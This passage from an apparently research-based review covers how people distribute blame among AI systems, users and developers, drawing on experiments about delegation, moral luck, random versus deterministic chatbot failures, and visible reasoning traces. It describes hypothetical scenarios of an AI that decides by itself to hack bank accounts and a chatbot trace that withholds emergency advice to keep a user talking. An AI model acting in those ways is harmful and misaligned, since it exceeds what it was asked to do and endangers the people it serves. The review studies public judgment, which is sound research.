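People may use machines to try to avoid blame, even if it does not work. Hüholt and Szech asked more than 5,000 participants to decide which of two charities would receive a donation, or to delegate the decision. In their first study, 17% delegated to an AI when they could, and 6.75% delegated to a person. In the second, those who delegated felt less responsible, particularly if the delegate was an AI. By contrast, *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) found no difference in felt responsibility or guilt between people who shared a decision with a machine and people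 who shared it with another human.

In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues put 788 people in a position close to that of an engineer who adjusts a system's settings. An algorithm reported die rolls for the participants, who earned more money for higher numbers and used a slider from 1 to 7 to set how much it would exaggerate. Showing them exactly what each setting would do had no significant effect on their choices. Labelling the ends of the scale "honesty" and "cheating" instead of "accuracy" and "profit" lowered the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56. A company that measures its chatbot's failure rate will therefore not necessarily choose safer settings, though the measurement would make it harder to plead ignorance.

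### Moral luck

Philosophers call it moral luck when we judge someone partly on things outside their control. A reckless driver who kills a pedestrian seems to deserve more blame than one who drove just as recklessly down an empty street. This conflicts with the control principle, described in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 15* as the view that people cannot be morally assessed for what is due to factors beyond their control. If the principle is right, two people who differ only in luck should get equal blame.

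Most people accept the principle when asked about it directly but break it when they judge particular cases, according to the magazine Nautilus. This may be partly because they judge wrongness and punishment differently. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) describes experiments by Cushman in which people judged how wrong an act was mainly by whether the person wanted and expected harm, regardless of whether any occurred. People may therefore think that both drivers acted equally wrongly and still want to punish only one of them severely.

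The law can be just as sensitive to luck. Cushman and colleagues imagine two brothers in Massachusetts, both poor shots. Jon tries to kill a rival and misses. Matt means only to frighten the rival, but hits him in the heart. Jon can expect roughly five to ten years in prison, while Matt faces a mandatory life sentence.

Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that focusing on intent might be fairer, but that punishing accidents may teach people when to be careful. He and his colleagues suggest that control mattered in the dice game for this reason. Punishment may change what a roller does if the roller can pick a fairer die next time, but it cannot if the roller has no choice. Their players met only once and anonymously, so they had nobody to teach. The researchers think that people bring to the laboratory a habit that makes sense when they will meet again.

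*To Punish or to Leave* adds that someone deciding whether to keep a partner, rather than whether to punish one, should look only at intentions, because intentions predict future behaviour better than accidents do. By the same reasoning, a hospital choosing a chatbot should care about its measured failure rate, not whether a particular patient was lucky. Gibson (2026) objects that evolutionary theories that treat blame mainly as a way of controlling partners do not account for how early in its emergence such judgment is sensitive to intention. But punishment can still teach, even if it did not evolve to do so.

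A large company can learn more about its risks from outcomes than a driver can. A reckless driver may go years without an accident and wrongly conclude that recklessness is safe. A chatbot that fails independently on one request in 1,000 will fail about 1,000 times in a million requests, and the total will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. Chance determines which users are harmed but barely affects the total. Penalizing the company for each harm is therefore nearly the same as penalizing it for its failure rate, which it can change. Luck matters much more for a start-up with only 1,000 requests, which has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures at the same failure rate.

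This is a reason to make companies pay for bad outcomes, but it does not show that an unlucky company deserves more blame than a lucky one that took the same risk.

### Two systems that fail equally often

Two hypothetical medical chatbots each give about 1,000 dangerous answers per million requests. System A has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on every request. System B always fails on a fixed set of requests, which make up 1 in 1,000 of those it receives, and never fails on the rest. The table assumes that test requests are a random sample of real ones and that System A's failures are independent of one another.

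| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure | 0.1% for every request | 100% for some requests, none for the rest |
| Chance that 3,000 different test requests reveal a failure | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that 100 test requests, each sent 30 times, reveal a failure | 95% | 10% |
| Chance that a failed request fails again | 0.1% | 100% |
| Failures per million requests if the software takes the majority of three answers | About 3 | About 1,000 |

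System A spreads the risk of failure evenly across patients, while System B concentrates it on some of them, perhaps those with a rare disease or those who describe chest pain in an unusual way. These patients may have a complaint of unfairness that System A's victims lack, because the chatbot fails them however often they ask. The maker of System B is more at fault only if it knew that the failures fell on a particular group or should have checked. For example, a company that tested its chatbot only on textbook descriptions had an obvious reason to suspect that it might fail on others.

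A broad random test is equally likely to expose either system, so being deterministic doesn't make System B's failures easier to discover. Repeating a small set of questions works well for System A but adds nothing for System B, which needs a greater variety of questions. But if a doctor suspects which symptoms cause trouble, a single question can expose System B. This approach doesn't help with System A, because its failures aren't tied to particular symptoms. A maker is at fault if it skipped a reasonable test that suited its system, so the same test plan could be adequate for one maker and careless for the other.

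The first complaint matters more for System B's maker than for System A's. System B's engineers can enter the patient's words, reproduce the failure and block or correct it. If they do nothing, they know that the next patient who types those words will get the same dangerous answer. System A's engineers would need almost 700 attempts for an even chance of seeing the failure again. Without a stored record of the conversation, they might also reasonably suspect at first that the patient had misreported it.

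Asking again helps only with System A. Its maker could ask the model three times and use the majority answer, which would prevent nearly all the failures for about three times the computation. When a wrong answer can kill someone, omitting this step is hard to justify. System B would give the same wrong answer all three times, which would falsely reassure a careful patient who asked again.

Before anyone complains, the maker of System A may be more at fault, because it has an easy remedy that works even if the maker has never seen a failure. System B's maker has less excuse for further harm once someone has reported a failure that its engineers can reproduce. In both cases, fault depends on what the maker could have found out and done, and randomness matters only because it changes which tests and remedies work.

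People may not judge the two makers this way. If they reacted as Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers did, they would blame System A's maker somewhat less because chance seemed to make the decision, even if the maker had ignored the easy remedy. This is a guess, because the dice games included nothing like System B.

Real systems can fail at random, but only on certain inputs. GPT-5's failures in the emergency case were random, yet all of them were on one of the two emergencies. Repeated runs would have revealed the problem only if the tester had included that patient's description.

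Both makers could also defend themselves by saying that their chatbot is 99.9% accurate. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that companies can use mathematical guarantees about a whole model as a scapegoat, by answering complaints about individual harms with the claim that the model is working within its expected error. For System A, the figure at least describes the risk that each patient faced. For System B, it does not show that the patients who got wrong answers had no chance of a correct one.

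## When people blame the machine itself, and where that blame goes

Players in the dice games could take money from one another but not from the die. An AI system can't pay either, but people can still blame it, and researchers have measured how much they blame it and whether its user or maker then gets less blame. Chance hardly comes up in these experiments, but they are relevant because randomness could make a machine seem more independent or more like a person, and they show how much such impressions affect blame.

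### An AI that robs a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI considers several options, decides by itself to hack into hundreds of bank accounts, and causes millions of dollars in losses. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Brown 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses (80 against 42) and better able to foresee them (68 against 38).

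In a second study, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided. When a malicious Brown ordered it to break into accounts at that bank, blame averaged 47 for the AI and 87 for him. When he asked only for money, as before, blame averaged 74 for the AI and 50 for him. In a third version, Brown merely mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided both to seek money and to steal it. The averages were then 73 and 49, so the AI drew no more blame for choosing the goal as well as the crime.

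Brown's guilt also differed between the versions, since he gave a criminal order in one and made an innocent request in another. That is enough to explain why blame of Brown fell from 87 to 50. The rise in blame of the AI from 47 to 74 is better evidence that autonomy matters, because the AI committed the same theft in both versions. But people may have blamed the AI less when Brown was plainly guilty.

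In these stories, an AI is autonomous if it chooses the means, or both the goal and the means. This is different from being random, because a deterministic AI could decide to rob the bank every time somebody asked it for money, and an AI that samples its words could follow a detailed order. The stories don't specify whether the AI would do the same thing if Brown asked again.

Carro and Lagnado suggest a possible connection between determinism and blame. People may see an obedient AI as a mechanism that reliably passes on its user's influence, and "mechanism" usually implies a deterministic process. If the AI has discretion, the link between the request and the theft is weaker, and people may blame the AI instead of the user. A random draw also weakens that link, so it might have a similar effect. They didn't test this, but an experimenter could tell some participants that the AI would have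 robbed the bank on every run, and others that it would have done so on three runs in ten.

### Swapping roles, adding a developer and splitting the system

In their third study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The table compares average blame in these stories with blame in the originals.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Blame | Who did the hacking | Blame |
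|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal from the bank | Human | 87 | AI | 47 |
| Steal from the bank | AI | 57 | Human | 87 |
| Make money | Human | 50 | AI | 74 |
| Make money | AI | 26 | Human | 94 |

In each role, participants blamed a human more than an AI that had done the same thing. When the instruction was to steal, they gave the human a blame score of 87 whether he gave the order or carried it out. When the instruction was only to make money, they put most of the blame on whoever decided to steal, whether human or AI.

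The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the story with a criminal order, the developer had learned from security tests that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the story with an innocent request, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally for ignoring test results and for not testing. If people react the same way to medical chatbots, a company that never tested the emergency case repeatedly would not avoid much blame by saying it didn't know the risk.

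Participants blamed the AI about as much when the story included a developer as when it didn't, but they blamed the user less, especially when he had asked only for money. Blame of the user fell even though the new stories added that he had left the system unsupervised. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could have blamed the developer without blaming the user any less.

In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the theft, and a tool that carried out the plan. When the user had asked only for money, blame averaged 70 for the language model, 79 for the tool and 28 for the user. The user's average was 50 when the story treated the AI as a single system. Describing a system in more detail may therefore lead people to blame its user less. But the comparison groups for both the developer and the split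 system came from the earlier study, so differences between the samples may have contributed to the results.

Sampling takes place in the language model, yet participants put slightly more blame on the tool that acted on the model's words. Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the system made the AI seem less of a cause, but their figure for the split system, 69 compared with 80 for the undivided AI, covers only the language model. The tool scored 78. Participants may have blamed whichever component was closest to the theft. If so, explaining how the model draws its words might do little to change where they place blame.

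### An AI with a name and a hobby

People may also blame an AI more if they think it has a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people about cases based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled African Americans as gorillas. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. The AI's average share was 7.8%. For each extra point participants gave the AI on a seven-point scale of how much mind it had, they assigned it about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less.

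These are correlations, so Joo then ran an experiment with 163 people in which only the description of the AI changed. In one story, an AI decided the order in which hospital staff received COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants read that the AI was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. Across the experiment, details like these raised participants' average rating of how much of a mind the AI had from 2.31 to 3.03 out of 7, and their rating of its fault from 2.36 to 3.03. Participants now rated each party separately, and the details did not reduce the company's fault rating. It averaged 6.04 with the details and 5.63 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

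In the last study, Joo again had participants divide 100% of the blame. The 101 participants read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was described as Tony, a fun-loving guitarist who could make intentional decisions, its share rose from 5.8% to 10.2%, and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. Joo used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Neither change would have been significant in a two-sided test.

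Even when it was described as having a hobby and a dog, the AI scored only about 3 out of 7 for perceived mind. This fits the research reviewed in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), in which people see less mind in AI systems than in living things, though the amount can vary with the AI's role and the context.

### Dividing blame and rating it separately

Whether a company benefits when people blame its AI can depend on how researchers ask the question. Suppose an observer of the emergency case rates the company's blame at 80 out of 100 and the chatbot's at 20. If she divides 100% of the blame between them in the same proportions, the company gets 80%. She then decides that the chatbot has a mind and raises its rating to 60, but keeps the company's at 80. The company's share falls to 80/140, or 57%.

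This arithmetic explains only a small part of the drop in the company's share of the blame in Joo's last study. If everyone else's share had shrunk in proportion to make room for Tony, the company's would have fallen from 29.5% to 28.1%. Instead it fell to 23.2%, while the programmer's share rose slightly. Participants may have used Tony as a scapegoat for the company, but with about 50 people in each group, the extra drop could also be due to chance.

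Separate ratings of blame are more useful for finding out whether the public still thinks a company behaved badly. Shares of blame matter more when a jury has to divide a fixed loss, because any fault assigned to one party reduces what is left for the others.

### Choice, intention and souls

Tony had both a hobby and the ability to make intentional decisions, so Joo's experiment can't show which of them accounted for the blame. Earlier research suggests that the ability to make decisions matters more. A news release from Brown University (2014) describes an experiment by Monroe, Dillon and Malle in which 197 people judged seven kinds of wrongdoing by five types of agent, including a robot. Blame depended on whether the agent could make an intentional and independent choice. Participants' belief in souls made little difference.

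Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) cite this experiment to explain why changing people's general belief in free will has little or no effect on their moral judgments. When people judge a wrongdoer, they consider whether that agent was able to choose, not whether free will exists. So someone could blame a chatbot without thinking it has a soul, but would probably need to think it could have chosen to give better advice. Random sampling would add to the blame only if people mistook it for the ability to choose.

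### Do people blame machines less than humans?

The role swap suggests that people blame a machine less than a human for the same act. Other experiments agree only in part.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could take its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Many people fell seriously ill if the season was dry, but nobody did if rain diluted the fertiliser.

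Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as to say that the human did, even when they could choose a more cautious phrase such as "had information". They blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less, particularly after a dry season. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it. Participants could not express this directly, because they rated only Jarvis and not the farming company he worked for. This drop in blame was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

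A medical experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found the opposite. It described a woman who goes to an emergency room after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm. The hospital's AI classifies her as non-critical, and she waits for eight hours. She then either gets medication or dies of a heart attack. Participants blamed the AI more when she died, and their blame of the hospital rose even more. They could blame the hospital and the developer as well as the AI, so blaming a human did not require them to spare the machine.

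Lima and colleagues found that people disagree about whether a machine can be blamed at all. They sorted the reasons participants gave for their ratings across three studies with 1,153 people in total, none of which compared the AI with a human doctor. People who wrote that the AI had made the decision or was to blame gave it about as much blame as its developer and user. Those who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it almost none. A statistical model explained about 44% of the variation in blame of the AI when it included these reasons, and about 3% when it didn't. This difference overstates how well attitudes predict blame, because a person who has just given an AI a high rating will naturally write that the AI is to blame. Still, the results show that an average rating near the middle of the scale can come from two groups with opposite views.

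In one of the three studies, some participants also read that the AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. The researchers wanted this sentence to make the AI seem more autonomous, but it didn't, and blame did not change. A sentence about sampling might fail in the same way, although in Björnsson and Shepherd's experiments, briefly describing a humanoid machine as deterministic or indeterministic did change what people thought of it.

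The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that if an autonomous weapon kills surrendering soldiers, there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible, because the machine can't suffer punishment and its commander couldn't control its decision. The philosopher John Danaher added that people will still want to punish someone and may pick the wrong target. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the scenario, a general sends out an aircraft whose pilot, either a human or an AI, bombs soldiers who have surrendered.

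Participants considered the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, but held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The average for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between versions, so the increase for the general seems to have roughly matched the decrease for the pilot. Participants still held the general less responsible than they held a human pilot for the same bombing. In the United States and Germany, average responsibility for the AI pilot was above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests many people don't find it absurd to hold a machine morally responsible.

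*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) studied cases where a human and a machine both act independently, in driving, medicine and the military. In the first two studies, participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, and this effect was about as strong for machines as for humans. In the third, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. Lima and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who wrote that the AI was to blame also blamed its developer slightly more.

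These results conflict less than they seem to, because the machine had a different role in each study. In Meier and colleagues' study it acted independently alongside a human, whereas in Kneer and Christen's it was sent by a general. People have an obvious reason to shift blame from a subordinate to a superior, but not to a colleague who did nothing wrong. Similarly, a developer may seem responsible for its AI as an employer is for its staff, so that people blame both the AI and the developer for the AI's faults. The research on cars that Nguyen and colleagues review is also mixed. In one experiment, people blamed an automated driver less when it and a human had both made errors, while in another they blamed automated drivers more than humans.

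In the emergency case, the chatbot is more like the AI pilot than an independent colleague, because a company trained it and offered it to patients. If people react as they did to the general, they will blame the company for much of what they would have blamed on a human adviser. None of these experiments shows whether people would be less ready to blame the company if the bad advice depended on chance.

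### Mock jurors who cannot blame the AI

A jury in an American injury case can't assign fault to an AI system, even if the jurors think the system deserves most of it. To find out where that fault goes, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in an online experiment. Each person judged two of four cases, for a total of 398 judgments. The cases involved criminals faking a kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI that deletes business data.

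In Phase 1, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. In Phase 2, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three. In Phase 3, they learned some of the legal rules that turn shares of fault into money, and could revise their shares while a calculator showed who would pay what. Few changed their shares enough to cross a legal threshold. Only the first two phases are needed to see where the AI's fault goes.

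Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both accidents, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants faulted the AI much more often for the leaked manuscript and the deleted data (40% and 37% of records) than for the kidnapping and the weight-loss plan (16% and 10%). The company had contributed to the harm in the first two stories but not in the other two.

Participants who blamed the AI disagreed about how independent it was. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and didn't want to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% for the same deletion, but thought it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

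Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user instead of the company. They calculated it in two ways, which can be illustrated with three participants who gave the same shares of blame for the leaked manuscript in Phase 1.

| Shares of fault (%) | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, all three participants | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
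| Phase 2 if the company takes the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Phase 2 if all three shares grow in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| First participant, Phase 2 | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second participant, Phase 2 | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third participant, Phase 2 | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The absolute calculation assumes the company should take all of the AI's 15%, and counts any increase for the victim or the user as leakage. The first participant has no leakage. The second has 8 points, 2 to the victim and 6 to the user. The third has 25 points, more than the AI's whole share, because this participant also reduced the company's fault.

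The proportional calculation excludes increases that come only from scaling the remaining shares up to 100%. It divides each Phase 1 share by 0.85, the part of the total that was not assigned to the AI. The second participant then shows no leakage, apart from rounding, while the third still shows about 17 points.

Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records in which the AI had some fault (73%) under the absolute calculation, and in 26 of 95 (27%) under the proportional one. The researchers left two records out of the proportional calculation because the AI had all the fault in them, so there was nothing to scale up. Blame leaked in about 18% of all 389 records that passed the checks under the absolute calculation, and about 7% under the proportional one.

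The 73% depends on a view about who ought to answer for an AI. Nguyen and colleagues give reasons for that view, such as that employers generally have to answer for their employees' mistakes, but they don't fully commit to it. A participant who thinks the company did nothing wrong may reasonably disagree. The 27% doesn't depend on this view and is better evidence that some people actively shift fault towards victims and users. Some of it may still reflect inconsistency, since people who divide fault twice won't always give the same numbers. The experiment had no group that repeated the task with the AI still included, so we don't know how much the shares would have changed anyway.

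Participants also answered alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case and may talk one another out of a sudden change. Real jurors would also never be asked to give the AI a share of the blame. Writing down 15% for the AI and then losing that option may make people treat the 15% as a separate amount that has to be reassigned.

The same experiment supports part of the path model of blame, which predicted who would get more fault much better than how much each would get. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the victim, the company and the user by whether each participant thought that party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. When two parties had both caused harm unintentionally, the one with more of these factors got at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares had been assigned to the parties at random. Parties with identical factors got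 similar shares in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% at random.

The four stories did not vary how random the AI was. If people see a random error as nobody's decision, they might assign the AI less fault in Phase 1 and have less to reassign in Phase 2. If they see the error as the AI's own choice, they could reassign more fault to victims and users.

### From randomness to mind to blame

Researchers have tested whether random behaviour makes a machine seem to have a mind, and whether people blame things that seem to have minds. If both are true, people may blame a chatbot more when sampling makes its answers vary at random. However, the tests of the two claims used different machines and different ideas of what a mind is.

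The evidence for the first step is mixed and comes from studies of imaginary beings. In Björnsson and Shepherd's study, an indeterministic humanoid seemed more conscious to people than a deterministic one. In Ebert and Wegner's, an alien that behaved randomly mainly seemed to choose more freely.

Joo's experiments are the best evidence for the second step, and the effect was modest, about two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no connection. Participants who saw more planning and self-control in AI systems gave the AI only slightly more fault (a correlation of 0.12), and the correlation for the capacity to feel pain and pleasure was 0.11. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. But Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems people use every day, while Joo asked about the AI in the story. Someone who has just read about a wrong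 may see more intention in whoever committed it, which would make Joo's correlations stronger.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* questions whether perceiving a mind is the right middle step. It argues that judging something free to act independently differs from crediting it with mental abilities, and matters more for responsibility in teams. The bank robbery fits this, because people blamed the AI more when it made the decision itself, although the story gave it no feelings or personality. But a machine, like a die, can seem random without seeming independent.

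If perceived choice is the middle step instead, the experiments with aliens and humanoids come closest to testing the whole argument, because they measured both choice and responsibility. But their results for responsibility were mixed, and none of the aliens or humanoids had harmed anyone.

Even if both steps hold for chatbots, blame might not rise, because changing answers can also look like a lack of skill. People may also see a different kind of mind in changing answers than in a name, a dog and a taste for hiking. Those details suggest a person with a life, and there is no evidence that changing answers do.

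An experiment could vary only the randomness in the emergency case and measure how much people blame the chatbot, and how much they see it as having a choice and a mind. If all three rose together, that would not show that people blamed the chatbot because it seemed to have a mind. To test this, the experimenter could convince half of the participants that the chatbot has no thoughts or wishes. If randomness increased blame only in the other half, the impression of a mind would probably be the reason.

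## How visible reasoning changes judgments of intent and blame

Some chatbots write a reasoning trace before they answer and let users read it. Suppose the relative in the emergency case opens the trace behind the bad advice. In it, the chatbot wrote that the symptoms could mean a heart attack, that a strained muscle was more likely, and that it would tell the patient to rest. The advice is no worse than before, but it is harder to dismiss as a fluke, because the chatbot now seems to have known about the danger and accepted it.

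People do consider intent and foreseeability when they judge an AI. In Carro and Lagnado's study, 26% of participants' explanations for their ratings of the AI that robbed a bank mentioned one or the other, compared with 20% that mentioned autonomy and 18% that mentioned the breaking of a norm. The story in that study simply stated that the AI had considered several options, whereas a reasoning trace seems to let the reader watch the AI consider them.

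A reasoning trace could make a chatbot seem more like a thinking being without making anyone blame it more. It could also increase blame even if it is wrong about where the answer came from. Evidence about whether a trace makes a chatbot seem to think, increases blame, or is accurate therefore doesn't settle the other two questions.

### Whether a trace makes a chatbot seem to have a mind

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that reasoning traces read like a person's account of thinking, which encourages people to see a mind. A typical trace starts from an assumption, reconsiders the evidence and revises the assumption. In their account, a user who defers to a chatbot must also believe that it knows more than she does. People see minds in one another too, but wouldn't let most of their acquaintances calculate a drug dose. This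 is an argument rather than an experimental finding. They also note that users often see something other than the full trace, such as a summary written by a smaller model or a label like "analysing".

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested short displays of "thinking". They asked 234 people in the United States to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. The chatbot replied to each with a suggestion. One group saw only the suggestions. Two other groups first saw a panel with the chatbot's thinking for five seconds. The thinking stressed empathy and reassurance for one of these groups and reliable, expert knowledge for the other. The researchers used the same instructions to generate everyone's suggestions, so that only the thinking would differ.

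| Average rating | No thinking | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Overall empathy (0–100) | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

Compared with showing no thinking, showing supportive thinking significantly raised ratings of emotional responsiveness, empathy and warmth. Showing expert thinking significantly raised only ratings of understanding and trust. Competence ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although participants who saw the expert thinking often praised the chatbot's competence in their comments.

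These ratings do not quite measure whether people think a chatbot has a mind. At the end of the study, participants also answered questions about whether chatbots have feelings and intelligence, and the three groups' answers did not differ significantly. People can apparently find a chatbot warmer without concluding that it feels anything. Some participants said the pause for thought made the conversation seem human, while others found the sympathy fake or patronising.

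The displays were a sentence or two about the chatbot's values, produced by a separate request to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The suggestion came from another request that was the same for all three groups, so the displays were not real traces of how it was produced. A couple of sentences can therefore change how people see a chatbot even if those sentences had no part in producing its answer.

Cox and colleagues did not measure blame, and nobody in their study came to harm. In the experiment by Monroe, Dillon and Malle, blame depended on whether an agent could choose, so people may not blame a chatbot more just because it seems warmer. On Waytz's theory, reading a trace should make people less inclined to imagine a mind, as learning about sampling should, because both explain the machine. But most traces explain it in words normally used for minds. A chatbot seems more like a person when its trace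 includes a note that the user needs reassurance than it would if the trace listed a higher score for "rest" than for "ambulance."

### Explaining a mistake

An explanation might reduce blame for an AI by making its mistake easier to understand, or by giving its user a chance to catch the mistake. Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues studied this in two experiments with 911 people in total. Participants looked at photographs of mushrooms and decided which they would pick, with help from an AI app called Forestly. They then imagined that a mushroom they had given a friend on the app's advice had poisoned the friend, and rated blame from 1 to 7.

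In the first experiment, about half of the 410 participants saw only the app's verdicts. The others also saw which parts of each photograph mattered most to the verdict, along with example pictures from the app's training data. Participants who saw these explanations blamed the AI less (3.72 against 4.15), a small but statistically significant difference. They blamed themselves about as much as the others did (5.53 against 5.34).

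The second experiment, with 501 people, tested three kinds of explanation separately, and none of them significantly reduced blame of the AI. Average blame was 4.53, 4.62 and 4.60 with the explanations and 4.72 without one. All three differences were in the same direction as in the first experiment, and the margins of error were wide enough to include an effect as large as the original one, so the results don't rule that effect out.

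In both experiments, participants saw the app explain its other verdicts, but the story about the poisoning mentioned only its advice. The results therefore concern leniency towards an AI that usually explains itself. People who read the app's reasons for the fatal verdict might react differently.

Participants' comments in the second experiment fit the part of the path model that deals with unintended harm. Most people did not think that anyone had meant to poison the friend. They wrote about what each party should or could have done, such as that the developers must check their app or that they themselves could have asked an expert. The ratings show a similar pattern, though only as correlations. People blamed the AI more when they considered it responsible for its actions (0.30), but blame was almost unrelated to whether they thought it had acted with intention (0.09) or had a mind of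 its own (0.01). However, hardly anyone credited the app with intentions, so there was little variation to correlate with blame. More people might credit it with intentions if they saw a trace that appeared to state one.

Explanations can also affect how much people blame those around a machine. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) drew on observations of a hospital delivery robot and ran an experiment that varied a robot's autonomy and transparency. People blamed the robot more when it was more autonomous. According to Lima and colleagues, they also blamed its users less when it explained why it had made a mistake. This makes sense if the explanation shows that the robot caused the mistake, rather than the way someone used it.

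The mushroom experiments found no such relief for users. In the second one, participants who had seen example pictures blamed themselves somewhat more than those without explanations (4.95 against 4.61), though the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. Timing may matter, because a user who sees beforehand that the app's example pictures don't match her mushroom can stop, while an explanation after the accident comes too late to act on. By the same reasoning, a patient who could have read about a possible heart attack in the trace might get more of the blame for staying at home.

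### When the stated reason is a bad one

An explanation reveals a reason, and some reasons make an act look worse. A nurse who sends a patient home because the tests were normal has an excuse, but one who does so because she wants to finish her shift does not. In Malle and colleagues' model, a good reason reduces blame for an intentional act and a bad one increases it. Unlike highlighted patches on a photograph of a mushroom, a reasoning trace can contain what looks like a motive.

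Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations may make an AI itself look blameworthy. People look for beliefs and desires when they decide whether an act was intentional, and an explanation seems to supply them. An AI that explains itself also looks more capable, and so better able to have prevented the harm. Since designers decide what the explanations contain, they could use them to make the machine or the person affected look responsible. For example, a loan applicant who is told that she lacked collateral may seem to have controlled the outcome, although the information is useless to her if she can't get any.

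A year later, Lima and colleagues tested part of this argument in the series of experiments that included the hospital AI, and the results did not support it. In the first experiment, 209 people read about an AI that rejected Taylor's application for a job as a software developer. The AI gave no reason, said she lacked experience, or said it rejected her because she was a woman. Giving a reason did not in itself change how much participants blamed anyone. The sexist reason increased blame of the AI's developer and, to a lesser extent, of the company that used the AI, but did not significantly change blame of the AI.

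The two medical experiments gave similar results. In one, participants blamed the AI slightly more when it said it had given a patient low priority because she was a woman than when it cited her lack of earlier health problems. In the other, some versions cited the patient's race, which real decisions about kidney disease sometimes take into account. The discriminatory reasons again made no significant difference to blame of the AI. Across the three experiments, the average effect of a discriminatory reason on blame of the AI was close to zero, and the effect on blame of the developer was the largest.

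A bad reason therefore led people to blame the humans behind the machine instead of making the machine a scapegoat. Participants may have taken the sexist explanation as evidence of how someone had built the system, much as they would blame the author of a biased questionnaire.

These experiments come close to testing a trace that states a harmful plan, but the AI gave its reason in a single sentence, with no sign that it had weighed anything, and that reason was prejudice rather than a plan to hurt someone. A longer text that recognised that the patient might die and proposed to keep this from him could lead people to see intent in the chatbot itself. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) makes this more plausible. Its 347 participants judged an AI that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and how much they blamed it depended strongly on whether they thought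 it was reckless, meaning that it knew of a substantial risk and took it anyway. A trace that mentions the risk looks like proof that the chatbot knew about it.

The table applies these findings to three traces that might precede the same bad advice. The last column is a prediction.

| Content of the trace | What a reader may conclude | Where blame may go |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a heart attack | The chatbot overlooked the danger | Mainly to the company, for poor training or testing |
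| A heart attack is possible but unlikely, so the patient should rest | The chatbot knew the risk and took it | More to the chatbot, and to the company for letting the answer through |
| The patient should rest, because mentioning a hospital would end the conversation | The chatbot put something else ahead of the patient's safety | More to the company whose interests this served, and perhaps to the chatbot |

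An experimenter could show each trace to a different group and tell half of each group that another run might have produced a different trace. That would show whether people still see a plan in a trace when they know it was partly random.

### How well people read traces

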